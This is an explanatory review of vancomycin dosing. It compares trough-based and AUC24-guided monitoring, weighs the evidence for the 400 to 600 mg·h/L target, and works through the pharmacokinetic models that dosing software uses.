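# Model-informed vancomycin dosing: forecasting from few blood levels and the safety of computed doses

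## What is vancomycin dosing trying to achieve, and why are blood levels needed?

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for serious infections with Gram-positive bacteria, such as staphylococci, streptococci and enterococci. Hospitals give it into a vein, and it stops the bacteria from completing their cell walls. The drug dates from the 1950s, but doctors mostly avoided it at first because they worried about toxicity and had newer antibiotics. It became important with the rise of methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA), strains of a common bacterium that resist most penicillin-related antibiotics, according to *Navigating Vancomycin and Acute Kidney Injury* (2025). O'Donnell (2026), in *IDSA/ESCMID Statement on Staphylococcus aureus*, calls *S. aureus* the leading cause of death from bloodstream infection worldwide. For MRSA bloodstream infections, *Treatment of Methicillin-Resistant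 Staphylococcus aureus (MRSA) Bacteremia* (2026) reports that US guidance lists two first-line drugs, vancomycin and daptomycin.

Too little vancomycin lets the infection continue, while too much can cause acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. This injury shows up as a rise in serum creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Most vancomycin studies define it as a rise of at least 0.5 mg/dL, or of 50% from the starting value, on consecutive daily readings. Rybak, Le and colleagues (2020) give this definition in the current US consensus guideline on monitoring the drug, and also mention a more sensitive threshold, a rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours. Published rates of injury range from 5% to 43% of patients.

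Vancomycin can harm the kidneys, which are also the organs that remove it from the body. The body hardly breaks the drug down, and up to 80 to 90% of a single dose can leave unchanged in the urine within a day (Coggins, Wade and Downes, *Advances in Pediatric Therapeutic Drug Monitoring*, 2026). So when a patient's kidney function declines, more of the drug stays in the body and may harm the kidneys further.

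### The arithmetic of exposure

A level is the concentration of vancomycin measured in blood serum or plasma, in mg/L. The level peaks after each dose, then falls to its lowest point, the trough, just before the next dose.

Two properties of the patient determine that curve. Clearance is the volume of blood freed of drug per hour. Volume of distribution is the apparent volume through which the drug spreads. If 1,000 mg raises the level by 20 mg/L, the drug behaves as though dissolved in 50 L. The half-life, the time the level takes to halve, equals 0.693 × volume ÷ clearance. With a volume of 50 L, it is 8.7 hours at a clearance of 4 L/h and 17.3 hours at 2 L/h.

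The usual measure of total exposure is AUC24, the area under the curve of concentration against time over 24 hours, in mg·h/L. It suits vancomycin because the drug's effect depends on sustained exposure more than on high peaks. AUC24 also has a simple relation to the dose. At any moment the body removes drug at a rate equal to clearance times level (L/h × mg/L gives mg/h). Summed over a day, the amount removed is clearance × AUC24. Once dosing has gone on long enough for each day's curve to repeat the last, which pharmacologists call steady state, the amount leaving in a day equals the amount going in. Therefore:

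AUC24 = daily dose ÷ clearance

A patient who receives 2,000 mg a day and has a clearance of 4 L/h reaches an AUC24 of 500 mg·h/L. The same dose at a clearance of 2 L/h produces 1,000. Volume of distribution doesn't change the AUC24 at steady state, but it affects how far the level swings between doses and how long steady state takes to arrive (about five half-lives).

The current target range for AUC24 is 400 to 600 mg·h/L, which is meant to kill the bacteria and spare the kidneys, though the evidence for it is mostly retrospective. The target is formally a ratio: AUC24 divided by the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), the lowest concentration that stops a given bacterium growing. In practice, clinicians assume an MIC of 1 mg/L, so the ratio and the AUC24 are the same number. Rybak and colleagues give three practical reasons for this assumption. More than 90% of MRSA samples in recent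 surveys had an MIC of 1 mg/L or less. Routine laboratory tests are accurate only to within one doubling, so they cannot reliably distinguish an MIC of 1 mg/L from 0.5 or 2. MIC results also typically take more than 72 hours, by which time the most important doses have already been given.

A pharmacist could in principle calculate a vancomycin dose without a blood level, by estimating clearance from creatinine, age and weight and multiplying it by the target AUC24, but the estimate is often too high. Rybak and colleagues report that formulas of this kind overestimate vancomycin clearance by roughly 40 to 50% in most cases. If a formula gives 4 L/h and the error is of that size, the true clearance is about 2.8 L/h, and 2,000 mg a day produces an AUC24 of 700 to 750 instead of the expected 500. Critical illness makes clearance and volume of distribution harder to predict, because failing kidneys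 lower the first and fluid leaking into the tissues raises the second, sometimes within a day or two. Hospitals measure blood levels because they reflect how the individual patient is handling the drug.

How much a single blood level reveals depends on how the drug is given. Under continuous infusion, a pump delivers the drug at a constant rate until the level becomes steady, and AUC24 is then 24 times that level. The target range corresponds to a steady level between 16.7 and 25 mg/L, and the exact time of the sample hardly matters. When the drug is instead infused every 8, 12 or 24 hours, the level rises and falls all day, and a sample means little without the times of the doses around it. The University Hospitals in Leuven, Belgium, therefore used separate targets of 20 to 25 mg/L for continuous infusion and 12.5 to 17.5 mg/L for troughs between intermittent doses (Gastmans, Dreesen and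 colleagues, 2022, *Systematic Comparison of Hospital-Wide Standard and Model-Based Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Vancomycin*).

### Monitoring by trough

Many hospitals still use the method that was standard for decades, which does not require AUC24. Under Montefiore Medical Center's *Vancomycin Dosing Guidance* (2026), from a New York hospital system, a 70 kg patient starts on 1,000 mg, given every 12 hours if the patient is under 80 and has moderately good kidney function. A nurse draws a trough within the 30 minutes before the fourth or fifth dose, and the pharmacist compares it with a target of 10 to 15 mg/L. A trough of 5 to 10 calls for a 25% larger dose, and one of 15 to 20 for a 25% smaller dose. If the trough is above 20, the next dose is delayed.

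The rule is easy to teach and needs one blood sample, but it is coarse. At steady state the trough rises in proportion to the dose, so a 25% increase raises a trough of 9.5 to about 12, which is inside the target, but raises a trough of 5.5 to only about 7.

A trough drawn just before the fourth dose may be well below its steady-state value. With 12-hourly dosing, that dose is due at 36 hours, when the trough has reached about 94% of its final value in the patient with a half-life of 8.7 hours but only 76% in the patient with a half-life of 17.3 hours. An early trough is therefore most falsely reassuring in the patient who is accumulating the drug. Sampling errors are also common in ordinary ward practice. Coggins and colleagues reported that 40% of trough samples were mistimed, most of them drawn too early.

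Results from a large hospital in Leuven give an idea of how well level-guided dose adjustment works. Gastmans and colleagues examined 308 pairs of consecutive levels from 154 adults. In 45.1% of pairs, the first level was in the hospital's target range. After staff adjusted the dose in the usual way, the second level was in range in 48.1% of pairs. Low levels became less common, but the share that were too high rose from 23.7% to 30.5%.

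### Why the same trough can hide different exposures

Even if staff hit the trough target every time, they would still not know the AUC24. The table shows three patients at steady state, each with a volume of distribution of 50 L and a dose every 12 hours. For simplicity, we assume each dose enters the blood instantly.

| Clearance (L/h) | Each dose (mg) | Peak (mg/L) | Trough (mg/L) | AUC24 (mg·h/L) |
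|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 380 | 19.9 | 12.3 | 380 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 32.4 | 12.4 | 500 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 52.4 | 12.4 | 667 |

A pharmacist following Montefiore's adjustment rule would not change any of the three doses, even though one patient's AUC24 is below the target range, one is within it and one is above it. The patient with fast clearance needs large doses to keep the trough up, and the high levels earlier in each dosing interval add to the AUC24 in a way that a trough measurement does not reflect.

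A trough gives a minimum for AUC24. The level never drops below the trough, so AUC24 must be at least 24 times the trough, or 360 mg·h/L for a trough of 15 mg/L and 480 mg·h/L for a trough of 20 mg/L. The trough doesn't give a maximum, so raising doses until it looks high enough protects against undertreatment but not overexposure.

It is less clear how often this matters in real patients. Coggins and colleagues cite a group of 40 children with *S. aureus* infections in whom trough and AUC24 were almost unrelated (r² = 0.082, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). They also cite two other paediatric studies with values of 0.68 and 0.80. In *Evaluation of Real-World Vancomycin Dosing and Attainment of Therapeutic Drug Monitoring Targets*, Bradley and Ng (2023) calculated that 27.9% of 305 vancomycin orders at a US city hospital that dosed by trough would bring the patient into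 the AUC24 target range.

A trough can also be below target when exposure is adequate. In 100 intensive-care patients, *Real-World Comparison of Trough- and Online-Bayesian-Calculator-Derived AUC0–24/MIC Target Attainment for Vancomycin Monitoring* (2026) found that only 20% had a trough between 15 and 20 mg/L, but 67% had an AUC24 between 400 and 600. Many had a low trough but adequate exposure, so a larger dose would have added risk for little gain. A calculator estimated the AUC24 values from a single level per patient, so they are not a gold standard.

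### The 2009 guideline and its replacement

The first US consensus guideline on vancomycin monitoring in adults, published in 2009, treated an AUC24-to-MIC ratio of at least 400 as the best predictor of treatment success. For serious infections, however, it recommended aiming for troughs of 15 to 20 mg/L as a substitute for AUC24, because calculating AUC24 then required several samples from one dosing interval and software that many hospitals did not have.

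In their 2020 revision, Rybak and colleagues no longer recommend monitoring the trough alone as a stand-in for AUC24 in serious MRSA infections. They recommend an AUC24 of 400 to 600, preferably reached within the first 24 to 48 hours. The usual starting dose for patients with normal kidney function is 15 to 20 mg per kg of body weight every 8 to 12 hours. They give two ways to find the AUC24.

One method uses two levels and some algebra. Staff draw a sample one to two hours after the infusion ends and another at the trough. For the patient in the table with a clearance of 4 L/h, the level would be 27.6 mg/L two hours after the dose and 12.4 mg/L at the trough, ten hours later. The rate of decline is ln(27.6 ÷ 12.4) ÷ 10, or 0.08 per hour. Extrapolating back two hours gives a peak of 32.4 mg/L. The area for one interval is the fall from peak to trough divided by the rate of decline, (32.4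 − 12.4) ÷ 0.08 = 250 mg·h/L, and two doses a day make 500. This gives the right AUC24 without anyone knowing the clearance beforehand. But the patient must be near steady state, and if kidney function changes the next day, the result is out of date.

The other way, and the guideline's preferred method, is to use Bayesian software. The software combines a population pharmacokinetic model (a statistical description of how earlier patients handled the drug) with one or two levels from the current patient. It can use levels drawn before steady state, so it can give an estimate on the first or second day.

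The recommendation covers only serious MRSA infections. Rybak and colleagues urge "extreme caution" in extending it to other bacteria or to milder MRSA infections, for which they found too little evidence to choose between trough and AUC24.

The 2020 US monitoring guideline still seems to be the latest version. Coggins and colleagues treated it as the newest in January 2026, and *Observed Trough-Based Vancomycin Dosing Decisions Versus Model-Predicted Bayesian AUC-Guided Recommendations*, from September 2026, still uses its target range to assess doses. That same month, the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) and its European counterpart released consensus statements on *S. aureus* bloodstream infection, which IDSA (2026) presents as guidance on risk, diagnosis and management of the disease as a whole. *Is it time to recommend AUC-based vancomycin therapeutic drug monitoring only?*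 (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Japan's 2022 guideline also moved to AUC24, while the Chinese guideline accepts either AUC24 or trough.

### How many hospitals have switched

The available surveys suggest that adoption of AUC-based monitoring has been slow. Bradley, Lee and colleagues (2021) polled US pharmacists twice for *Assessment of Institutional Uptake of Vancomycin AUC Monitoring One-Year Post Guideline Publication*. In mid-2020, 29.8% of 202 respondents said they had adopted it, and a year later 42.8% of 138 said so.

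Liu and colleagues surveyed 131 Chinese hospitals in August 2023. Only 59.5% monitored vancomycin levels, and 10.7% used AUC24. Respondents most often blamed cost (70.2%) and lack of knowledge (65.2%). The survey went out through a social-media group and nearly nine in ten of the hospitals were large tertiary centres, so the share of all Chinese hospitals that monitor levels is probably lower.

These counts are three to five years old, and the true share today may well be higher. Recent reports from single institutions describe different practices. Würzburg University Hospital in Germany now uses software to dose all intravenous vancomycin by AUC24, whatever the bacterium (Gundlach, Surat and colleagues, *Implementation of Pathogen Independent Model Informed Precision AUC-based Dosing of Vancomycin*, 2025). Montefiore Medical Center still uses troughs but has lowered the target to 10 to 15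 mg/L, reasoning that this range matches an AUC24 of 400 to 600 with less kidney injury. In a Tennessee veterans' health system with no official policy, seven of 24 pharmacists surveyed said they dosed by trough, three by AUC24, and thirteen by a mixture of the two (Parvaz, Hendrickson and colleagues, *Policy Matters*, 2026).

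## How strong is the evidence for the target range?

Dosing software calculates a dose from a target, so any error in the target causes a proportional error in the recommended dose. For a patient with a clearance of 4 L/h, a target AUC24 of 410 gives a dose of 1,640 mg a day, and a target of 590 gives 2,360 mg. The second dose is 44% larger, yet both targets are within the range of 400 to 600. The lower bound comes from studies of cure and the upper bound from studies of kidney injury.

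### The lower bound of 400

The case for AUC as the right measure began in mice. According to the pharmacists' website IDStewardship, S. Ebert presented an experiment in 1987 in which AUC predicted vancomycin's effect on *S. aureus* better than other measures of exposure did. The figure of 400 came later, from a study of people with pneumonia. In *Pharmacodynamics of vancomycin and other antimicrobials*, Moise-Broder, Forrest and colleagues (2004) looked back at patients with *S. aureus* infections of the lower airways. Among 50 patients, those with an AUC24-to-MIC ratio of at least 350 recovered more often. In an analysis of 34 patients, a ratio of at least 400 was associated with eradication of the bacteria.

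This is little evidence for a worldwide target. Jorgensen, Dresser and Dalton (2020), in the debate article *Should Therapeutic Monitoring of Vancomycin Based on Area under the Curve Become Standard Practice*, point out that the AUC calculation included other antibiotics the patients were taking, some of which do not work in proportion to AUC. They add that 63% of the bacteria were not MRSA, and that eradication from airway samples has uncertain clinical value.

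The cut-offs also came from a method that tries the possible dividing lines in a dataset and keeps the one that best separates good outcomes from bad. In a small dataset, the chosen line can easily reflect chance, so it needs to be tested in new patients. Later studies using this method found thresholds from 211 to 667. Laboratory technique explains some of that spread. A test strip called Etest gives higher MICs than broth microdilution, the reference method, and so lower ratios for the same exposure. The Japanese *Clinical Practice Guidelines for Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Vancomycin* cite an estimate that a ratio of 400 by broth microdilution corresponds to 226 by Etest.

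The best argument for 400 is that several later studies landed close to it. The 2021 meta-analysis *The monitoring of vancomycin* lists thresholds of 393, 398 and 399 from three studies of MRSA bacteraemia (bacteria in the bloodstream) in Korea and Australia, and 451 from a study of septic shock. However, these studies calculated AUC24 in different ways. The Australian researchers used the daily dose and creatinine clearance, a bedside estimate of kidney function in mL/min:

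AUC24 = daily dose ÷ {[(creatinine clearance × 0.79) + 15.4] × 0.06}

This formula doesn't use measured vancomycin levels. If it overestimates clearance by the 40 to 50% that Rybak and colleagues reported for such formulas, a computed value of 398 corresponds to a true AUC24 of about 560 to 600. The Japanese guideline describes a similar mismatch for a US group, which found efficacy cut-offs of 521 on the first day and 650 on the second but considered them equivalent to roughly 400 in other papers. A modern program set to 400 may therefore aim for a lower exposure than patients actually had in the studies behind that target. One of the Korean studies did find its threshold of 399 with a Bayesian method, so the mismatch doesn't explain every threshold near 400.

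Dividing by the MIC can also create a misleading link between the ratio and treatment failure. Two patients with an AUC24 of 500 have ratios of 500 and 250 if their bacteria have MICs of 1 and 2 mg/L. If bacteria with higher MICs are harder to treat for some other reason, a low ratio will predict failure even though both patients had the same exposure. Jorgensen and colleagues call this a spurious correlation. It matters in practice because software users assume an MIC of 1 for everyone.

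#### PROVIDE and other tests in new patients

*The Emperor's New Clothes* (Lodise, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2020) reports PROVIDE, the most direct test of whether more vancomycin cures more people. The study followed 265 adults with MRSA bacteraemia at 14 centres. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient died within 30 days or still had bacteria in the blood after at least seven days. The researchers set two thresholds in advance for the ratio on the second day of treatment, 650 if the MIC was measured by broth microdilution and 320 if it was measured by Etest.

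Treatment failed in 18% of patients, and those above the thresholds did no better than those below. The researchers found no other threshold above which patients did better. Kidney injury occurred in 26% and was more common at higher AUC24. Patients with a second-day AUC24 of 515 or less had the best chance of avoiding both treatment failure and kidney injury.

PROVIDE gives a good reason not to raise AUC24 much above 500. It barely tested the figure of 400, because few patients were below it. It also recorded only about 48 treatment failures, so it could have missed a modest benefit from higher exposure.

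Direct tests of the 400 threshold have given it little support. Jorgensen and colleagues found five studies that set the threshold at 400 in advance. Only one, in 51 children, found a better clinical response above 400, and it found no significant difference in deaths or eradication of the bacteria. None of the five reported a sample size calculation, so they may have been too small. *Validation of Vancomycin Area under the Concentration—Time Curve Estimation* compared early responses above and below a second-day AUC24 of 400. The difference was significant only in low-risk MRSA infections, but the US guideline recommends the target only for serious ones.

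A recent study of a different bacterium is more favourable to the target range. In *The optimal target of vancomycin area under the curve*, Worrasan, Pongchaidecha and Santimaleeworagun (2026) examined 120 patients at one Thai hospital with enterococcal endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining and valves. They estimated AUC24 afterwards with Bayesian software, so the estimates did not affect care. Among patients with a first-day ratio of at least 450, 10.3% died within 30 days, compared with 26.2% of those with a lower ratio. At steady state, the best cutoff was 420, with mortality of 10.9% above it and 32.1% below.

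These are large differences, but they are based on only 19 deaths, and the researchers chose both cut-offs using the same patients whose survival they then compared. Differences in MIC also make the result harder to interpret. About one patient in six had bacteria with an MIC of 0.5 or less, which at least doubles the AUC24/MIC ratio at a given AUC24, compared with an MIC of 1. In the study's favour, failing kidneys raise AUC24 and also make death more likely, which would tend to hide a benefit of high exposure.

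### The upper bound of 600

High exposure is more consistently associated with kidney injury. *Vancomycin Area Under the Curve and Acute Kidney Injury* (Aljefri, Avedissian and colleagues, 2019) pooled eight observational studies with 2,491 patients. In the five studies that measured AUC over the first 24 hours, patients with lower exposure had an odds ratio for kidney injury of 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.56). If a quarter of the high-exposure patients had kidney injury, that ratio implies about 11% of the low-exposure patients did. For AUC from 24 to 48 hours, two studies gave an odds ratio of 0.45 (0.27 to 0.75).

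Aljefri and colleagues set the threshold between low and high AUC24 at about 650 mg·h/L based on the individual studies' thresholds, not the pooled data. Those thresholds ranged from 550 to 700, and the one prospective study among them had used 650. The researchers accepted each study's own threshold if it was within 100 mg·h/L of 650, so a patient with an AUC24 of 600 could count as "high" in one study and "low" in another. They warn against treating 650 as a strict cutoff because toxicity rises continuously.

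Later work supports the continuum and suggests that it starts lower. *Vancomycin Exposure and Acute Kidney Injury Outcome* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2020) analysed 291 patients from CAMERA2, a randomised trial of adding a second antibiotic to standard treatment for MRSA bacteraemia. The trial's safety board had stopped it early because of kidney injuries in the combination group. The risk of kidney injury was fairly flat up to a second-day AUC24 of about 300, then climbed steadily. The AUC24 threshold that best separated patients with any kidney injury from those without was 470, rising to 526 for the most severe grade.

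The second antibiotic complicates this finding, because flucloxacillin or cloxacillin, which most patients in the combination group received, raised the odds of kidney injury almost fivefold. Liu, Tong and colleagues found no significant relation between AUC24 and kidney injury among the 176 patients who took neither drug, but only 14 of those patients had kidney injury. The AUC24 values also came from trough levels alone.

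Other studies also found that the risk of kidney injury rises within the recommended range. Lodise, Scheetz and colleagues (2022), in *Associations Between Vancomycin Exposure and Acute Kidney Injury*, found this in patients with MRSA bloodstream infections. In intensive care, *Relationship between nephrotoxicity and area under the concentration–time curve of vancomycin* estimated each AUC from two levels and linked both AUCs between 500 and 600 and those above 600 to kidney injury. If these associations are causal, a program that treats 410 and 590 as equally good ignores a real difference in risk. Lodise, Scheetz and colleagues ask whether doctors could safely aim below 400, but the missing efficacy data make that hard to answer.

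### Does high exposure cause the injury, or result from it?

Healthy kidneys remove vancomycin, so a high AUC24 can be a result of kidney injury as well as a cause. Suppose a patient on a continuous infusion of 2,000 mg a day has a clearance of 4 L/h, a volume of distribution of 50 L and a steady AUC24 of 500. Septic shock then damages the kidneys and halves the clearance to 2 L/h. If the dose stays the same, the drug accumulates, and AUC24 rises to about 680 over the next 24 hours and 880 over the 24 hours after that. Creatinine also takes time to build up in the blood, so doctors may diagnose kidney injury only after AUC24 has passed 650. The patient's chart would then show high exposure followed by kidney injury, even though vancomycin did not cause the injury.

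The problem affects almost every observational study of vancomycin toxicity. Among patients on similar doses, those with high AUC24 mostly have poor kidney function, and they are often sicker. In one of the studies that Aljefri and colleagues pooled, patients with kidney injury had a typical severity score of 20.5, compared with 13 in patients without it. Cause can also run in both directions in the same patient, since failing kidneys let vancomycin accumulate and the accumulated drug may injure them further.

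One remedy is to measure exposure before injury sets in. Liu, Tong and colleagues repeated their analysis with AUC24 from the first day, while kidney injury in their patients appeared after 4.5 days on average. Risk still rose with exposure, but less steeply than in the second-day analysis. Reverse causation may have inflated the second-day result, but a true toxic effect that takes more than a day to develop could also explain the difference. *Vancomycin Trough and Acute Kidney Injury*, a study of 500 adults, averaged only troughs from before the injury. Neither approach fully solves the problem, because kidney function can decline before creatinine rises.

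In animal experiments, researchers choose the dose and the animals start out healthy. In *Twenty-four hour pharmacokinetic relationships for intravenous vancomycin and novel urinary biomarkers*, Avedissian, Pais and colleagues (2019) gave rats vancomycin and measured KIM-1, a protein that damaged kidney cells release into urine. An AUC24 of 482 corresponded to 90% of the maximum rise in KIM-1. This is strong evidence that vancomycin itself harms kidneys. The value is close to the human thresholds, but that may be partly luck, since the rats received larger doses for their weight and KIM-1 is a more sensitive marker than creatinine. Even in rats, injury can raise the measured AUC24 within the day, so it is more reliable to compare animals by assigned dose than by measured exposure.

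Randomly assigning patients to a higher or lower AUC24 would test whether AUC24 itself affects their outcomes. Aljefri and colleagues, whose search ended in January 2018, found no randomised trials.

### Is AUC monitoring worth the extra work?

Nearly everyone in this dispute now accepts that the old trough target of 15 to 20 mg/L exposed patients to unnecessary risk. They disagree about whether hospitals should switch to AUC24 or aim for lower troughs.

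Claeys, Brade and Heil, who argue for AUC in the 2020 debate article, cite simulations in which the trough explained only half the variation in exposure between patients. They also cite a study of 100 patients in which troughs of 10 to 15 were about as likely as troughs of 15 to 20 to reach a ratio of 400. They concede that neither method has good evidence of better cure rates, and they argue for AUC mainly on safety grounds. Aljefri and colleagues pooled two studies that compared the methods and found an odds ratio for kidney injury of 0.68 (0.46 to 0.99) in favour of AUC monitoring.

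Jorgensen and colleagues make the strong counterargument that lower doses could explain the whole benefit in those two studies, whether pharmacists monitored AUC or troughs. Many or all of the patients in the trough groups had a trough target of 15 to 20 mg/L. The switch to AUC lowered doses, and typical troughs fell from 15 to 12 mg/L in one study and from 14.4 to 9.7 mg/L in the other. Jorgensen and colleagues expect little difference between AUC monitoring and a trough target of 5 to 15 mg/L, which neither study compared. They also cite clinical studies in which trough and AUC24 were far more closely related (r² of 0.88 to 0.95) than in some of the paediatric data that Coggins and colleagues reviewed.

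In *Vancomycin advanced therapeutic drug monitoring*, Dilworth and Schulz argue that AUC estimates in the first days of treatment are futile for most patients, because doctors usually start vancomycin before they know the cause of the infection and stop it within a few days. Dilworth and Schulz would rather spend pharmacists' time elsewhere. *Should Therapeutic Drug Monitoring Based on the Vancomycin Area Under the Concentration-Time* (2021) goes further, arguing that hospitals would gain more by using less vancomycin and removing the source of infection sooner. Claeys and colleagues answer that Bayesian software can reduce the burden of monitoring, citing a hospital study with fewer blood samples per patient after the switch.

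Lowering the trough target gets much of the likely safety benefit with little extra effort. It doesn't help patients who clear the drug quickly and have an AUC24 of 667 despite a trough of 12, as in the earlier table. Such patients have well-functioning kidneys, though, and it is unclear how often the excess exposure harms them. The argument for AUC monitoring is stronger for patients who need weeks of treatment for a confirmed MRSA infection than for those who will stop after two days.

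### Other bacteria, continuous infusion and children

Hospitals often apply the target well beyond serious MRSA infections. Islam (2024), in *Vancomycin AUC-Based Dosing Practices in a Non-Teaching Community Hospital and Associated Outcomes*, described a US hospital that used AUC dosing for all Gram-positive infections, although only 17.6% of the patients studied had confirmed MRSA. A single target is simple, and doctors usually have to choose the first doses before they know which bacterium is causing the infection. Dividing the AUC by the MIC is also supposed to make exposures comparable between bacteria.

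That last assumption needs evidence for each species. The Sanford Guide, a reference on antimicrobial treatment, calls for data on the right AUC24 for methicillin-susceptible *S. aureus*, coagulase-negative staphylococci and streptococci. Some data now exist for enterococci. Worrasan and colleagues found survival cut-offs within the usual range and linked a steady-state AUC24 of 650 or more to kidney injury. *Impact of vancomycin area under the curve in early or later phase*, a multicentre study of enterococcal bloodstream infections, found more kidney injury at values of 700 or more.

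Continuous infusion can deliver the same AUC24 as separate doses without the peaks. If peaks contribute to toxicity, an AUC24 of 600 should therefore be safer by continuous infusion. Rat experiments have not settled whether they do. In *24-Hour Pharmacokinetic Relationships for Vancomycin and Novel Urinary Biomarkers*, O'Donnell, Rhodes and colleagues (2017) found that AUC and peak predicted KIM-1, a marker of kidney injury, about equally well. In critically ill adults, *Continuous Versus Intermittent Infusion of Vancomycin* pooled 11 studies and found 53% lower odds of kidney injury with continuous infusion, and no effect on mortality. Patients on continuous infusion were also more likely to reach their exposure target, so steadier dosing may account for some of the difference. Aljefri and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether toxicity thresholds from one method of infusion hold for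 the other.

The target for children relies heavily on adult evidence. *Impact of initial vancomycin pharmacokinetic/pharmacodynamic parameters on the clinical and microbiological outcomes* notes that few studies have related exposure to outcome in children with MRSA bacteraemia. It studied a small group at one centre, estimated AUC24 from troughs alone, and recorded too few deaths for a reliable analysis. Newborns differ even more from the adults in PROVIDE and CAMERA2, because their kidneys are still maturing and their clearance can change within weeks.

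## How does a model turn one or two levels into a forecast?

The dose needed to reach a target AUC24 depends on the patient's clearance. Staff cannot measure clearance directly, so software infers it from a few levels, often only one. In *A hybrid machine learning/pharmacokinetic approach outperforms maximum a posteriori Bayesian estimation*, Hughes and Keizer (2021) analysed 4,679 adults with at least two vancomycin levels each. Only 43% had more than two, so about half of the forecasts they tested relied on a single earlier level.

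Model-informed precision dosing means choosing one patient's dose with a pharmacokinetic model, usually after updating the model with that patient's blood levels. According to the pharmacology discussion list PharmPK, the idea goes back to papers by Lewis Sheiner and colleagues from 1972 onwards. The method needs an equation for how the drug level rises and falls, a statistical description of earlier patients, and a rule for combining the two with a new measurement.

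### From doses to a curve

The simplest equation treats the body as one well-mixed compartment of volume V. Drug leaves it at a rate proportional to the level, and the rate constant is k = CL ÷ V, where CL is clearance. Bertrand and Mentré (2008), in *Mathematical Expressions of the Pharmacokinetic and Pharmacodynamic Models*, give the solution for a dose D infused over T hours. At t hours after the infusion began, and once it has ended, the level is:

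C(t) = [D ÷ (T × CL)] × (1 − e^(−kT)) × e^(−k(t − T))

The part in square brackets is the level the infusion would approach if it never stopped. The next factor is the fraction of that level reached in T hours, and the last accounts for the decline since the infusion ended.

For example, a patient with a clearance of 4 L/h and a volume of 50 L might receive 1,000 mg over one hour every 12 hours. The elimination rate constant k, which is clearance divided by volume, is then 0.08 per hour. If the infusion continued indefinitely at that rate, the level would plateau at 250 mg/L. After one hour it reaches only 7.7% of that, or 19.2 mg/L. Eleven hours later, just before the second dose, the level is 8.0 mg/L.

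Because the body clears vancomycin at a rate proportional to its blood level, the contributions of separate doses to that level add up. Software can therefore account for a late, missed or changed dose by summing the equation over the doses the patient actually received. For this patient, the trough is 11.0 mg/L before the third dose and 12.2 mg/L before the fourth.

At steady state the sum has a short form. Each dose contributes e^(−kτ) times as much as the dose after it, where τ is the dosing interval, and adding up that endless series amounts to dividing by 1 − e^(−kτ):

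C(t) = [D ÷ (T × CL)] × (1 − e^(−kT)) ÷ (1 − e^(−kτ)) × e^(−k(t − T))

This gives a steady-state trough of 12.9 mg/L, to go with the AUC24 of 500 mg·h/L already worked out for this dose and clearance.

### What a second compartment adds

Vancomycin doesn't really mix instantly. It enters the blood and then spreads more slowly into other tissues, so the level falls quickly at first and slowly later. A two-compartment model describes this with a central volume V1, which includes the blood, a peripheral volume V2, and a flow Q between them:

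V1 × dC1/dt = infusion rate − CL × C1 − Q × (C1 − C2)

V2 × dC2/dt = Q × (C1 − C2)

The solution is a sum of two declining exponentials, each with its own half-life. Colin, Allegaert and colleagues found in *Vancomycin Pharmacokinetics Throughout Life* (2019) that two compartments fitted their data much better than one, while a third brought little visible improvement. In their model, a typical 35-year-old weighing 70 kg has a V1 of 42.9 L, a V2 of 41.7 L, a clearance of 4.10 L/h and a Q of 3.22 L/h. These values give half-lives of about 3.3 and 20 hours.

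Steady-state AUC24 is still the daily dose divided by clearance, but with a final half-life of 20 hours, it takes about four days to reach steady state. The patient in the one-compartment example reaches it in under two. A program that uses the wrong model structure can therefore misinterpret an early level by counting drug that is still spreading into the tissues as drug the kidneys have removed.

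### The population model

*Implementing Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models* (Mena, Garcia and Bustos, 2023) describes a population pharmacokinetic model as a combination of compartment equations, covariate effects, and terms for the remaining variation. A covariate is a patient characteristic, such as weight or creatinine, that the model uses to predict clearance or volume.

Colin and colleagues built theirs by pooling 14 datasets, with 8,300 levels from 2,554 patients ranging from premature newborns to the very elderly. Its equations for clearance and volume are:

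V1 = 42.9 × (weight ÷ 70) × e^η1

V2 = 41.7 × (weight ÷ 70) × e^η2

CL = 5.31 × (V1 ÷ 42.9)^0.75 × maturation × decline × creatinine effect × e^η3

The flow Q scales with V2 in the same way that clearance scales with V1. The η terms are the patient's own deviations from the typical values, and they are zero until a level is available. The other factors in the clearance equation are:

Maturation = A^2.89 ÷ (A^2.89 + 46.4^2.89), with A in weeks

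Decline = 1 ÷ [1 + (A ÷ 61.6)^2.24], with A in years

Creatinine effect = e^(−0.649 × (creatinine − typical creatinine for age))

A is postmenstrual age, which is counted from the mother's last period and so is about 40 weeks more than age since birth. Maturation reaches one half at 46.4 weeks, roughly six weeks after a full-term birth, and decline reaches one half at 61.6 years. The model also adjusts for two of the datasets. Patients with blood cancers cleared the drug 29% faster than others, and a study that sampled newborns by heel prick needed different distribution values.

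For a 75-year-old who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, the decline factor is 0.39, which lowers clearance from 5.31 to 2.05 L/h. Because typical creatinine at that age is only 1.04 mg/dL, the model lowers clearance another 10%, to 1.84 L/h. On 2,000 mg a day, the predicted AUC24 is about 1,090, compared with 488 in the typical 35-year-old. This forecast is a priori, meaning it is made before any level is available.

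Colin and colleagues added the covariates in stages, which makes it possible to see how much each one explains:

| Covariates in the model | Unexplained spread in clearance | Typical error in predicted levels |
|---|---|---|
| Weight and maturation | 58.0% | 39.0% |
| Plus decline with age | 47.7% | 32.6% |
| Plus creatinine | 34.7% | 28.2% |

The errors are for the same patients who supplied the data, so they are probably smaller than a hospital would see in new patients. Critical illness and burns made no further difference once the model included age, size and kidney function. The researchers excluded patients on dialysis or on machines that take over the work of the heart or lungs.

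#### The variation that remains

Models usually describe the spread between patients as log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of clearance follows a bell curve. This prevents negative clearances and makes a clearance below half the typical value as likely as one above double it. If typical clearance is 4 L/h and the standard deviation is 0.3 on the log scale, about two thirds of patients lie between 4 × e^(−0.3) and 4 × e^(0.3), or 3.0 and 5.4 L/h.

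In their final model, Colin and colleagues report a spread of 27.9% for clearance, but clearance in that model also varies with V1, which has its own spread. If the two deviations are independent, the total spread in clearance is about 34% on the log scale. Among adults who all resemble the typical 35-year-old, 95% would then have clearances between 2.1 and 8.0 L/h. A dose of 2,000 mg a day would give them AUC24s from about 250 to 950, and choosing a different starting dose would not remove that uncertainty.

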